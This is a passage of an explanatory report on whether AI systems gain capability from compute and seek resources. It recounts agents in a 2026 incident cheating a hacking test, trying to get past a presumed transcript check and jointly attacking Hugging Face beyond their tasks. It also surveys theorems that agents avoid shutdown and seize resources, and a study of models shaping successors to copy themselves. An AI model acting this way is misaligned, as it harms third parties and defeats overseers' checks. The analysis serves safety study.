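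A team of eight has the lowest cost per agent, but another size may suit the owner better. *Reliable agent engineering should integrate machine-compatible organizational principles* (2025) suggests a method from the economics of firms, which is to compare two designs that differ by one agent and ask whether the extra agent's contribution is worth its added cost, including maintenance. An owner with plenty of spare compute might go well beyond eight if the results were valuable enough.

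### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, a much larger group of agents began working together without anyone planning it. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what happened. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Ryan Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They spent six days at OpenAI examining about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning.

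OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill, and intended each to work alone. The test's developers estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of its tasks are impossible to complete in the way the instructions require. Agents stuck on such tasks looked for ways to cheat and discovered that they could leave messages for one another. About 1,200 of them exchanged over 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, mainly to find out how the test's scoring worked. About 95 per cent of the attacking agents were copies of one internal OpenAI model, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI has released publicly.

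The group organised itself quickly. Three hours after the first message, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. The agent that started the message board later gave its notes to a new agent with the same task and a much larger budget. The new agent became a coordinator and sent hundreds of assignments, about 10 per cent of all those on the board while it was active. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work that traced back to this coordinator.

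Agents also invented rules for working together. They named owners for shared pieces of work and used words such as HOLD and VETO to stop others from interfering. When the main list of messages grew too long, one agent created a separate mailbox for its replies, and others copied the idea. After an agent accidentally posted in another's name, some began to sign messages cryptographically, and at least 19 agents had sent 429 signed messages by the end of 13 July. During the attack, agents specialised in different parts of the work. No agent had formal authority over the others, but over 90 per cent of the 533 agents already established on the board when the attack began quickly joined it.

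Some of the coordination was poor. One agent proposed a risky step, allowed about 40 seconds for objections and went ahead when none came. Another had its work overwritten despite posting a HOLD. The main coordinator complained of duplicated effort, and at least one agent acted on a signed message without checking the signature. But the rules sometimes worked. When the owner of a shared file stopped responding, a teammate announced a countdown, gave others time to veto and then replaced the missing file. The owner thanked the teammate when it came back.

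Wijk and colleagues think the group reached some milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, even with a very long run. But the group had not found a general way to defeat the scoring by 13 July, and the investigators say it is hard to tell how much of the coordination helped and how much was a distraction. The group had grown without hiring anyone, but it ran on hardware that others controlled. Early on 12 July, a large fraction of the agents stopped at the same moment, probably because something outside the group ended their runs. The eleven agents ranked as the most important coordinators of the attack were all gone by then or soon after, and activity fell sharply.

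The transcripts also bear on the population estimates. The figure of 35 million worker-years is based on about 288,000 tokens per working day. Many of the transcripts contained millions of tokens, from runs that lasted a few days at most. Either each of these agents did weeks of human work in a few days, or this kind of work takes many more tokens than that rate implies.

The report has several weaknesses as evidence. The three investigators had too much material to read themselves, so they relied on AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack. They warn that these agents made mistakes and may have exaggerated how impressive and well coordinated the group was. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, although the investigators say they note in the text any removals that were important to their conclusions.

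### Loyalty and shared mistakes

The agents on the board cooperated more freely than economists would expect of 1,200 strangers. They usually gave away discoveries without asking for anything in return, and Wijk and colleagues noticed no attempts to free-ride on others' work. Some agents ran experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks, because the results could help the rest. Omohundro had expected copies to protect themselves. Several agents did hesitate, and one withdrew an experiment after judging the risk too high.

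Many of the volunteers had little to lose, however, because they had almost used up their budgets or had concluded that the scoring would fail them anyway. Cooperation also usually served an agent's own task. In a sample of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour, an automated analysis found that 97 wanted information about the scoring or access to it, and only 21 gave helping others as a reason. OpenAI had also trained its agents to collaborate in some situations. Almost all of the agents had similar tasks and training as well as the same weights, so we can't tell from the incident how much of their loyalty came from being copies.

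The evidence that shared weights make communication easier is better, though still indirect. Agents often understood messages that seemed to contain too little information to make sense. Wijk and colleagues suggest that the agents may have had a shared context because they were copies of the same or similar models, working on the same or similar tasks. This would reduce one of the drawbacks that Kim and colleagues measured, because the sender can leave out whatever the recipient would work out in the same way.

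The same similarity can spread mistakes. Within hours, the agents had found a way to produce the answers that the test required. But they had also read a paper about the test and concluded that the scoring included a check of their transcripts, which would reject any answer they had obtained improperly. Hundreds of agents spent days trying to get past this check, but OpenAI had not included one, and they could have received full marks by submitting the answers. Testing the assumption was difficult because an agent's run ended when it submitted its answer. The group did correct itself where evidence was easier to get. For instance, when some agents reported cases that didn't fit a theory about why their machines kept restarting, others dropped the theory.

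A majority vote among copies of a model reduces errors less when the copies share mistakes. If each copy gets a question wrong 20 per cent of the time, independently of the others, a vote among five copies is wrong about 6 per cent of the time, and a vote among a hundred is almost never wrong. But if half of the errors come from something all the copies share, they are all wrong together on one question in ten, and no number of copies can bring the error rate below 10 per cent. Copies of a language model don't always give the same answer, because their output is partly random and they may have different information in working memory. Voting therefore removes some errors, but not those that the weights make likely every time. Kim and colleagues note that it improves results on short problems where agents need not act over many steps.

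An owner could reduce this risk by using different models or by training groups of copies for different jobs, as Amodei suggests, but the systems would then coordinate less well. Either choice could also weaken the copies' loyalty, and an AI system that creates modified copies of itself may have trouble controlling them.

Shared weights can also make refusal more uniform than it is among employees. Many of the agents that encountered the attack on Hugging Face noted that it was outside their task, but Wijk and colleagues describe only one that declined to take part at all. If the developer had trained the model to refuse reliably, hundreds of agents would presumably have refused, because copying a model also copies its tendency to refuse.

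## Whether more compute makes a system more capable

Running more copies of a model doesn't make any one of them more intelligent, as Genewein and colleagues point out, so copying alone gives little support to the self-change reading. Extra hardware could improve a single system if its operator used more inference compute on each problem, or if a developer trained a better model to replace it.

In *More compute, more capability*, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, describes a model's ability as a curve showing its score at each level of inference compute. Using more compute on a problem moves the model along its curve, while better training produces a model with a higher curve. A person can also solve harder problems with more time to think, but she can't buy more hours in a day.

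### Longer and wider search

An operator can have one copy of a model work on a problem for longer, or have many copies try it separately and keep the best result. If a single attempt has a 1 per cent chance of success, a hundred independent attempts have a 63 per cent chance of producing at least one solution, and 300 have a 95 per cent chance. Repeated attempts help only if the model has some chance of solving the problem and someone can recognise a correct answer.

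*When Agents Slow Down* (Liu, Mang and colleagues, 2026) derives a general rule for problems whose solutions are better or worse rather than right or wrong. If one actor makes ten independent attempts with a model and another makes one, each of the eleven attempts is equally likely to be the best. If there are no ties, the first actor therefore wins ten times out of eleven, whatever the problem. In Elo ratings, which rank chess players by their results against each other, those odds correspond to a lead of 400 points. A hundred attempts beat ten with the same probability, so every further 400 points takes ten times as much compute as the last.

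Liu and colleagues compared this rule with the progress of four AI agents on 14 open-ended problems, such as writing faster code for chips. Each agent worked on each problem in five separate sessions of up to 100 million tokens. Several agents at first gained more than 400 points per tenfold increase in tokens, because they could build on their earlier work. At the largest budgets, all four gained less than that, and an operator would have done better to start again. On a shape-packing puzzle, three sessions that shared 100 million tokens beat one long session by 264 points, enough to win about 82 per cent of comparisons. They also beat ten short sessions by 355 points.

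Expert human programmers gained more from extra time than AI agents did. On contest problems that both groups attempted, the agents levelled off within a day, while the strongest people kept improving for days and overtook them. Liu and colleagues think the people were learning about the problem as they worked. An agent has to summarise its earlier work whenever its working memory fills up, and its weights don't change. However, the human contestants were among the best in the world, and the study compared the two groups by hours rather than cost. An owner with more hardware could have run many more sessions in those hours.

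On other tasks, extra compute keeps helping up to much larger budgets. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tested up to 12 models on seven benchmarks. The models had 5 million to 100 million tokens per attempt, depending on the benchmark, and could submit many answers. Scores kept rising well past the usual test budgets in advanced mathematics, hacking and command-line tasks. On a benchmark of medical conversations, every model's score levelled off within the usual budget. AISI believes that compute helps most where an agent can check its own work, for example by running code.

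The clearest figures come from AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, which reports that each doubling of the token budget raised success rates on hacking tests by about the same amount. If a doubling adds four percentage points, for instance, going from 2 million to 64 million tokens adds 20 points, and adding another 20 takes a budget of about 2 billion. About 8 per cent of the tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. An average run at 50 million tokens still cost only about 10 dollars.

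One of AISI's tests, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model finished it with fewer than 30 million tokens. AISI found that with up to 100 million, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview finished in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps, while the older Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 16. It also found that a later version of Mythos finished in six of ten. The larger token budget made success possible, but how often a model succeeded also depended on its training.

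Older models often stopped improving early, and AISI dates the change to models released since November 2025. A plateau measured on one generation may not apply to the next. McFadyen and colleagues also warn that the test itself can cause a plateau, for instance by limiting turns or handling the agent's memory poorly.

### The cost of each further gain

The philosopher Toby Ord (2025), in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, examined a METR chart of what people and AI agents cost on software tasks of different lengths, measured by the time a skilled person would need. A human engineer costs about eight times as much for an eight-hour task as for a one-hour task. By Ord's reading, OpenAI's GPT-5 cost about 13 dollars per human-equivalent hour on 45-minute tasks but 120 dollars on two-hour tasks. The cost of a whole task therefore rose from about 10 dollars to 240, roughly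 25 times, for a task 2.7 times as long.

Every model on the chart eventually reached a plateau. Ord marks the start of the plateau at the point where a 10 per cent increase in spending lengthens the tasks a model can do by only 1 per cent. At that rate, doubling the length of the tasks would take 1,024 (2^10) times the money. He warns that the prices for OpenAI's models were estimates and may have been several times too high. If they were all too high by the same factor, the ratios between the dollar figures would still be correct.

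Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, has since tested what compute achieves on unsolved mathematical problems. *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) presents a benchmark of 68 conjectures that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or popularised. The mathematician Thomas Bloom chose them for their interest and difficulty, and all were open in August 2026. A model must prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check proofs, using at most 300 dollars and 72 hours per conjecture. Five models made one attempt at each. A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two, and the others solved none.

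Epoch AI then tried again with GPT-6 Astra, often with larger budgets or a different set-up. Across all attempts, the model solved five problems at a total cost of over 220,000 dollars, compared with two problems for roughly 20,000 dollars in the benchmark run. The average cost of a solution rose from about 10,000 dollars to 44,000.

This comparison is rough because the extra attempts weren't a test of scaling. Budgets, set-ups and numbers of attempts varied, and one more solution would have changed the ratio noticeably. The 20,000-dollar figure for the first run is also too low. Adamczewski and Bloom explain in *FrontierMath Erdős* that OpenAI hadn't yet published its prices, so their software charged GPT-6 Astra at an older model's rates, about half the real ones. Attempts that reached the limit had actually cost 545 to 572 dollars. The model also solved a third problem in that run for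 405 dollars, but the official score excludes it because it was over the limit. With these corrections, the first run cost about 37,000 dollars and solved three problems, so spending about six times as much produced 1.7 times as many solutions.

Most of the money was spent on failed attempts. The three additional problems cost between $363 and $1,384 per solution, and the model solved two of them only once in three attempts. It made 172 attempts on 56 other problems and solved none of them. The extra spending seems to have helped mainly by giving the model more tries at a few problems it could solve. The Lean requirement may have hidden some of its ability, because formal proofs can be very long. An earlier 18-page proof by an OpenAI model took 1.2 million lines of Lean to formalise.

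Some of the unsolved problems were soon solved. By 29 October 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) listed 17 solved problems, many of them from the more than 700 proofs OpenAI released that month. The count doesn't separate the effect of a better model from the effect of a larger budget.

These measurements can be expressed with the formula R^α from the discussion of returns, where R is spending and a lower α means returns diminish faster. The exponents below are calculated from the figures above, most from only two points each.

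| What the spending buys | α | Spending needed to double it |
|---|---|---|
| Length of task, human engineer (Ord) | 1 | 2 times |
| Length of hacking task, leading models (AISI) | 0.65 | 3 times |
| Erdős problems solved, GPT-6 Astra (Adamczewski and Bloom) | 0.29 to 0.38 | 6 to 11 times |
| Length of software task, GPT-5 (Ord) | 0.31 | 10 times |
| Length of software task, start of the plateau (Ord) | 0.1 | 1,024 times |

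The AISI row is based on AISI's estimate that, 80 per cent of the time, leading models complete hacking tasks of about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and about 14 hours with 50 million, a 20-fold increase in tokens. The rows measure different things, so their order is weak evidence of which model is best. But all the AI figures show diminishing returns, and the returns shrink further as a model nears its limit. The engineer's figure of 1 applies only to tasks she can do, because paying her more doesn't let her solve a problem that is beyond her.

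An actor can gain as much capability by waiting for prices to fall as by spending more. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), a reply to Ord, estimates that the cost of reaching a fixed level of ability falls by a factor of very roughly 5 to 10 each year. Scoring about 27 per cent on a set of difficult mathematics problems took 43 million output tokens in April 2025 and 5 million that December. At the faster rate, a gain that costs ten times an actor's budget today would fit within that budget in a year. This weakens the advantage of acquiring compute early, because rivals get the lower prices too.

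### Training a better model

Developers first train a language model to predict text, and its prediction error tends to fall smoothly as compute grows. Genewein and colleagues report that performance often follows an approximate power law. For error, the law has the form E = k × C^(−α), where E is the error, C is training compute, and k and α are constants. If α is 0.05, an illustrative value, cutting the error by 10 per cent takes about 8 times the compute, and halving it takes about a million times (2^20). If α is 0.1, the same improvements take about 3 times and 1,024 times the compute.

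Genewein and colleagues use an estimate that effective compute across the field grows about tenfold a year. At that rate, with α at 0.05, the error would fall by about 11 per cent a year. Even a small fall in error can have a large effect on long tasks. If a task has 50 steps and one mistake ruins it, a model that gets each step right 95 per cent of the time succeeds in about 8 per cent of attempts. At 99 per cent per step, it succeeds in about 61 per cent.

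A scaling law doesn't show how fast useful skills improve. Genewein and colleagues say that if each equal step in ability needs ten times the effective compute, progress will be slow even while compute grows exponentially. If ability grows in proportion to compute, they say, ability will grow exponentially too. They think anything in between is possible. Some abilities have seemed to appear suddenly as models grew, but later analyses suggest that at least some of these jumps came from how researchers scored the tests.

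Chips alone are also not enough, because a bigger model needs more data. DeepMind's Chinchilla model outperformed larger models that had been trained on too little data for their size. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that high-quality text will run out later this decade. Developers may be able to replace it with simulations, practice problems and the models' own best work, all of which take compute to produce. If so, an actor could use its hardware to produce more data in fields where a computer can check the results, such as programming.

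Another form of training, reinforcement learning, has a model practise tasks and strengthens whatever earned a reward. Ord has argued that it improves models little for the compute it uses, because matching a 100-fold increase in inference compute takes a 10,000-fold increase in this kind of training. He based this mainly on a chart OpenAI published with its o1 model, in which 100 times more inference compute raised scores on a mathematics contest from about 20 to 80 per cent, while 100 times more training raised them from about 33 to 66 per cent. Epoch AI calls the evidence thin, because the chart has few points and no numbers on its compute axis. It adds that a better training method can more than double the rate at which scores rise with training compute, as one comparison at a much smaller scale found.

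Epoch AI agrees with Ord that reinforcement learning helps largely by letting models make good use of longer reasoning. This may explain why AISI finds that newer models gain more from large budgets. If so, much of the benefit an actor gets from training would depend on whether it also has enough compute for inference.

### Arguments that intelligence tops out

In theory, compute can keep improving a system for a very long time. Genewein and colleagues base this on AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent that considers every computable explanation of what it has observed and plans accordingly. No computer could run AIXI exactly, but some programs come closer to it as they get more compute. The brute-force versions need very rapidly growing amounts of compute for each equal improvement, so they have little practical use.

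More compute can add little to a program's ability to plan ahead. Suppose a program has ten options at each step of a plan and checks every combination. Looking one step further ahead takes ten times the compute, so a thousandfold increase adds only three steps. If good judgement lets the program ignore all but three options each time, the same increase adds about six. Genewein and colleagues say that naive search fails on nearly every serious problem, including chess, and that breakthroughs have come from more efficient search. An actor that acquires hardware would therefore also need better methods to get much from it.

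Others argue that even perfect methods would soon stop helping. The economics writer Noah Smith, on his blog Noahpinion, treats intelligence as the ability to extract information from data, and says that no amount of thinking can extract more than the data contain. Smith quotes the AI researcher François Chollet, who compares improving intelligence to making a ball rounder, which makes little difference once the ball is nearly spherical. He also quotes Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who predict that AI won't do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting events such as elections, because chance accounts for most of the remaining error.

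More data may not help much either in forecasting a chaotic system, because tiny errors in measuring its present state grow exponentially in the forecast. If an error doubles every day, measurements a thousand times as precise extend a useful forecast by only about ten days.

These are good reasons to doubt that compute would let a system predict or control everything, but they apply more to some fields than to others. Election forecasts may already be close to as accurate as anyone can make them, while AISI's tests show that recent models had not reached their limit at hacking. An AI system, or a company using one, could direct its compute to the fields where more compute still improves results. It would also only need to do better than its opponents, not come close to perfection. The claim that people are already near the limit at most important tasks is a conjecture, and Smith presents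 it only as a possibility.

Smith also expects large gains from AI even if the conjecture is true. A factory's know-how is often spread among hundreds of employees who couldn't fully explain it, and an AI system with enough sensors might reconstruct it. He suggests some phenomena may follow patterns too complex for a person to grasp or explain but regular enough for an AI system to use, as human language seems to. Both depend on memory and processing speed, which better hardware does improve. They would support a version of the self-change reading in which the system gains new abilities without becoming much better at ordinary reasoning.

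Genewein and colleagues discuss a different limit, which they call the abstraction barrier. Today's models learn mainly from human writing, so they may be able only to recombine concepts people have already formed. A model trained on an equally large body of text from before Newton would probably not have arrived at general relativity. If so, more compute would make a model faster and more thorough within existing ideas, but testing new concepts against the physical world would still take as long as the experiments do.

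The Erdős results are some evidence on this point, though they are hard to interpret. The conjectures GPT-6 Astra disproved include one from 1931 that mathematicians had worked on for decades. But Adamczewski and Bloom note that solutions to open problems often combine known techniques in a new way, and that experts need time to judge whether a proof contains a significant new idea.

### Whether the successor is the same agent

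A system that buys more inference compute can easily be described as making itself more capable, because the same weights run before and after the purchase. A larger model has different weights, and it doesn't start with the old model's working memory unless someone copies the records across. A system that pays to train a larger model may be more like a parent paying for a child's education than a person improving herself.

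The answer depends on what makes an agent the same over time. If it is the final goal, as Bostrom suggests, a successor with the same goal is the same agent with greater ability. To produce one, the old system would have to control the training and know how to give the new model its goal, which human developers can't yet do reliably. *Eigenism* (2026), a philosophical account of AI identity, treats continuity as a matter of degree, so a successor that kept some of the old system's distinctive memories or part of its core pattern would be partly the same agent. On this view, a rational AI system would welcome upgrades to its capabilities but resist changes that erased those memories or fundamentally altered that pattern.

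Models may also differ in whether they treat a successor as themselves. *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026) describes a test in which five models with different ideas of what they are could configure a successor's training to make it a continuation of themselves, a subordinate or a system that followed the operator. According to the study, a successor may inherit a model's objective and preferences, which could give the model a reason to reproduce itself instead of following its instructions. These choices are evidence of how a model behaves when it helps train another, but they can't establish whether the two are the same agent.

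For anyone else affected, it matters more whether the successor pursues the same ends as the first system. If it does, it will pursue them more capably, whether or not it counts as the same system. If it doesn't, the first system has used its resources to create a potential rival. A system that couldn't predict which would happen would have a reason to buy inference compute for itself instead, despite the diminishing returns.

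## Decision models of whether an agent will seek resources

An agent that would benefit greatly from money or hardware may still not try to get them. Whether it tries depends on what it wants, what it would have to give up to get the resources, and what it could lose in the attempt. Philosophers, computer scientists and economists have built formal models of this choice. Most describe agents in general, so they would apply to people as well as AI systems.

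### Human wants and AI goals

People want resources for needs, comfort and status, as Bostrom observes, and the first two become less pressing as a person grows richer. Economists often represent this by assuming that each doubling of a person's wealth is worth the same to them. Suppose a woman with 100 million dollars is offered an even chance of tripling her money or losing nine-tenths of it. On this assumption she should refuse, because the loss would hurt her about twice as much as the gain would help. A system with the same amount, whose only goal was to make as many paperclips as possible and which could always make them at the same cost, should accept, because the bet would leave it with 155 million dollars on average.

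The contrast isn't always this sharp. Status depends on having more than other people, so someone who competes for it may never have enough. An AI system's goal, meanwhile, need not be open-ended. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. If so, intelligence alone would not give a system human wants or the goal of making endless paperclips.

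Bales (2024), in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, distinguishes broadly scoped goals, which cover long periods and large scales, from narrowly scoped ones. A stock-trading system has a broad goal if it aims to make as much money as possible, by any means and with no end date. If it aims only to advise, within the next minute, on one trade, its goal is narrow and it has little use for a bigger budget. Bales thinks it is an open empirical question whether AI systems will develop broad goals.

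The technology researcher Eric Drexler doubts that AI systems will seek resources by default. In *The Resource Frame*, Drexler (2026) argues that people expect intelligent things to compete for resources because every intelligence they have met came from evolution. Evolution keeps the organisms that survive and reproduce, so animals' mental abilities all developed to help them survive. AI developers instead adjust a model's parameters until it does better at tasks, and they do not measure the model's own survival. Drexler compares this to breeding cattle for docility. He says the usual result is a system that applies its intelligence when someone gives it a job and has no project of its own.

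Drexler accepts that a system might learn to seek power by imitating the people whose writing it was trained on. He thinks such habits would depend on context and be easier to change than a drive that everything else had evolved around. He also accepts the instrumental convergence thesis for systems that act on long-term final goals, but objects to applying it to every sufficiently intelligent system, including those that only reason about goals.

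The argument that AI systems didn't inherit an evolved drive to acquire resources is a good reply to anyone who thinks intelligence brings that drive with it. It is a weaker reply to the instrumental argument, which doesn't depend on an inherited drive. Evolution also gave people limits, such as tiredness, boredom and sympathy, and a system that didn't inherit the drive to acquire might not have inherited these either.

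Much therefore depends on what developers choose to build. Drexler says he only has to show that some designs are both capable and controllable, while his opponents have to show that every sufficiently capable system is dangerous. That is a fair point about what is possible, but companies may not choose the controllable designs. Levinstein and Rushing (2023), in *Robustness and Resource Control*, expect considerable economic pressure to build systems that pursue goals effectively.

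### Resources in other regions

*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) gives an early mathematical version of the convergence argument. Its model divides the world into regions. At each step, an agent decides how to spread its resources over the regions, and fixed rules determine how each region changes and what resources the agent has at the next step. The agent may care about what happens in only some of the regions.

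An agent may interfere with a region it is indifferent to if doing so gives it more resources to use elsewhere. Suppose an agent has 10 units of resources and two steps to use them. It cares only about region A, where each unit it spends achieves one unit of its goal. In region B, spending 4 units at the first step yields 9 at the second. If the agent ignores B, it achieves 10 units of its goal. If it spends 6 units in A and 4 in B, then spends the 9 it gets back in A, it achieves 15. If people live in B, the agent will leave them alone only if it values keeping the region as it is at more than 5 units.

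The general result is similar. According to a summary by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Soares was executive director, powerful agents in the model have an incentive to reshape the places where people live unless the agents value those places for their own sake. Agents trade and cooperate as long as they gain more that way than by taking resources by force. MIRI adds that the model isn't meant to be surprising. Its main use is to show which assumptions are enough for the conclusion, including the assumption that stripping a region yields more resources than it uses.

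Whether an AI system would gain by using force against people depends on how they respond. In the example, the agent would no longer take B's resources if resistance made it use up more than 9 units instead of 4, and it would choose trade over force if the inhabitants gave it the same 9 units in exchange for 3. Bales gives several reasons why trade might be the better choice for an AI system. War uses up a lot of resources, even for the winner, and people would probably retaliate. They could fight back with the AI systems they still controlled, and in a world with many competing systems they could ally with some against others.

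Bales also separates the power to do things from power over others. Convergence arguments concern the power to do things, because being able to achieve things helps with most goals. An inventor who cures cancer gains this kind of power without taking any from anyone else. An AI system might still want power over people, either to use their labour or to stop them from interfering. Bales points out that a weak system could not get such power, and a vastly superior one might have little use for it because it would have nothing to gain from human labour and nothing to fear. Domination would benefit only a system somewhere in between, if there is such a range. But even a system with no interest in controlling people could harm them by using up land or energy that they needed.

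### Keeping options open

The most influential theorems on power-seeking come from Alexander Turner and colleagues, who published them in 2021. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, explains and criticises them. In their model, an agent moves between a finite number of states and receives a reward in each. Later rewards count for less, by a discount rate γ between 0 and 1. Turner and colleagues define the power of a state s as an average over all the reward functions that the agent might have:

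Power(s) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × average of [V*(s) − R(s)]

Here V*(s) is the total discounted reward from the best plan that starts in s, and R(s) is the reward for being in s now. The formula subtracts R(s) because that reward does not depend on the agent's ability to shape the future. The factor in front keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1.

Suppose the rewards are independent and equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. A state that the agent can never leave then has a power of 0.5. A state from which it can move to any of k such states has a power of k/(k + 1), which is 0.75 for three options, 0.9 for nine and 0.99 for 99. More options always mean more power, but under these assumptions each further option soon adds very little.

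Turner and colleagues prove that if the futures open to an agent in one state include a relabelled copy of those in another, the first state gives the agent at least as much power under most reward functions. They also prove that if two moves lead to separate parts of the environment, the move that keeps more options open is at least as likely to be the best one under most reward functions.

"Most" here means most of the ways to shuffle any given assignment of rewards among the states. For example, an agent that can choose between shutdown, worth 3, and two other permanent states, worth 2 and 1, will shut itself down. But in four of the six ways to arrange these rewards, shutdown is not the best choice. Turner and colleagues conclude that agents will tend to avoid shutdown, which would leave them in one state forever. They also conjecture that agents who care almost as much about the distant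 future as about the present will tend to accumulate resources at other agents' expense.

Thorstad objects that an agent acts on the rewards it has, and that shuffled versions of those rewards show little about how it will behave. For example, he would help an old lady across the street rather than rob her, and listing other crimes he could commit against her, such as blackmail or murder, doesn't make him more likely to commit one. Training doesn't pick an AI system's goals by shuffling numbers. If training is reasonably good at instilling concern for people, it may rarely produce goals that favour harming them, however many such goals one can write down.

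He also describes a way to reverse the result by replacing the single shutdown state with a large network of harmless states, which he calls Dreamland. The agent can do things like count sheep there but can never leave. If Dreamland has nine permanent states and the rest of the world has three, an agent with random rewards will choose Dreamland three times out of four. Either agents would behave like this, in which case the danger is easy to remove, or they would see that Dreamland is much the same as being switched off, in which case the number of states is a poor guide to what they will do.

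Thorstad's objections are convincing against predictions made by counting, because the count depends on how the modeller divides up the world. But training itself could still favour systems that keep their options open, because developers reward success, and a system that runs out of money or loses access halfway through a long task will fail at it.

### The price of power

Neither of these models requires the agent to give up more for power as it takes on stronger opponents. The economist Joshua Gans includes this requirement in *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (2018), which models what he calls the paperclip apocalypse. His model starts from the "jungle economy" of the economists Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein, in which a stronger agent can take everything a weaker one has.

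Gans ranks people by strength, from 0 for the weakest to 1 for the strongest, and gives each of them some resources. The AI system starts with no strength or resources, and its only goal is to make paperclips. If it became stronger than every person and could always use more resources, it would take everything.

Gans argues that a paperclip-making AI with enough metal could still use resources to learn how to make paperclips from other materials, and would continue until using one more unit of resources gained it only one more usable unit. Even a goal of exactly one million paperclips might not limit the AI's resource use, because it could never be quite certain of its count and might keep using resources to recheck it.

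Strength is expensive, however. The system chooses a level of strength, y, at a cost c(y), and takes everything owned by people weaker than y. It keeps

F(y) − c(y),

where F(y) is the total that those people owned. The cost rises faster and faster as the system grows stronger. Suppose that everyone owns the same amount and that the world's resources add up to 1, so that F(y) = y. The table compares two illustrative cost functions.

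| Strength chosen (y) | Resources seized | Kept if cost is y²/4 | Kept if cost is y² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.19 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.44 | 0.25 |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.61 | 0.19 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 0 |

The system does best by taking everything at the lower cost and by stopping halfway at the higher cost, because overcoming anyone stronger would then cost more than that person owns. Gans shows that a system will take everything if, at every level of strength, the next person's resources are worth more than it costs to overcome her. If the cost curve steepens at least as fast as people's resources grow with their strength, this only has to be true of the strongest person.

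How much the system takes also depends on how resources are distributed. At a cost of 0.75 × y², it would take two-thirds of the resources if everyone owned the same amount, but all of them if people's wealth were proportional to their strength, because the strongest people would also have the most to take.

The system must also carry out each step using only resources it has already taken. Because it starts with nothing, it can begin only if overcoming the weakest person requires no resources. Gans notes that philosophers usually address this problem by supposing that the system persuades people to help it or trades its services for what it needs.

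### An AI system's own control problem

Gans assumes that an AI system can improve itself only by creating other AI systems with specialised goals, and that to gain power it must create one that specialises in power. The paperclip system is then in the same position as a person deciding whether to switch on a dangerous AI. Gans says that a creator faces a control problem when the new system has different interests from the creator's, wants more resources than the creator and everyone weaker own, and will become stronger than the creator.

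A power specialist would meet all three conditions. It would seize everyone's resources, including its creator's, and use them to become stronger still. The paperclip system refrains from creating one because it would end up with no paperclips, whereas without the specialist it could make at least some. The paperclip system can safely create research specialists, which might, for example, find a way to turn wood into suitable metal. Research specialists have no power to seize anything, and they would avoid creating a power specialist for the same reason as the paperclip system. All these systems would have to get their resources through voluntary trade, and people would be no worse off than before.

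The paperclip system might try to design a specialist whose goal was to collect resources and hand them over. Gans thinks this would fail because the specialist could never be sure that it had finished. As long as it saw some chance that its creator would need more power, it would keep accumulating, and it would be stronger than its creator. He is less confident about a system that could improve itself while keeping its original goal. It would need no independent specialist and would face only the costs in the table. Gans says his paper can't settle whether this is possible.

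A paperclip system might gain strength without creating anything that had a different goal by renting more hardware and running a thousand copies of itself, provided that the copies stayed loyal. It might also do so by using the hardware to reason for longer. Gans's reassuring result therefore applies best to a system that has to train a new kind of successor whose goals it can't be sure of. The result also requires the paperclip system to recognise a danger that the person who switched it on missed or ignored.

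Several of the model's assumptions probably make seizure easier than it would be in reality. Only the AI system can buy strength, while each person's strength is fixed, so nobody arms against it. People can't form coalitions, and the system loses nothing by using its power. Under these assumptions, a system slightly stronger than the strongest person could rob everyone on Earth one at a time. In reality, even rulers with armies lose office when enough of their supporters desert together.

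Gans's calculation also leaves out the risk that others will take what the AI system has seized. If the system stops at a strength of 0.5, half the population is still stronger and, by the rules of the jungle, could take those resources. If the calculation included this risk, the system would have a reason either to buy more strength or to avoid attracting attention.

### What the models assume about people

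The models of the agent that strips region B and the agent that keeps its options open include no difference between people and AI systems. The first agent could be a mining company, and the second could be a student choosing a degree. Gans's model includes a difference, because only the AI system can buy strength, but he assumes it rather than deriving it from anything about computers.

His model could represent real differences between people and AI systems as differences in the cost of power. For a person, this cost includes finding employees, supervising them and keeping them loyal. If an AI system could recruit and direct copies of itself at a lower cost, its cost curve would be lower. In the table, cutting the cost of strength to a quarter changes the best choice from taking half of the world's resources to taking all of them. But people who use AI systems might lower their own costs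 too, and the model does not include them.

The conjecture about accumulating resources applies to patient agents, and AI systems could also differ from people in how patient they are. An AI system with backups could in principle plan for centuries, far longer than a person expects to live. But a system that expects its developer to replace it within a year may plan less far ahead than most people do, unless it cares about what happens afterward.

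Levinstein and Rushing add that the same resource is worth different amounts to agents with different abilities and starting positions. They distinguish three meanings of power:

- control over resources that matter to humanity, such as money, materials or other people's work;
- being well placed to achieve one's own goal whatever happens, as a traveller is if she can afford a taxi when the bus breaks down;
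- being well placed to achieve many different goals, which is useful to an observer who doesn't know what the agent wants.

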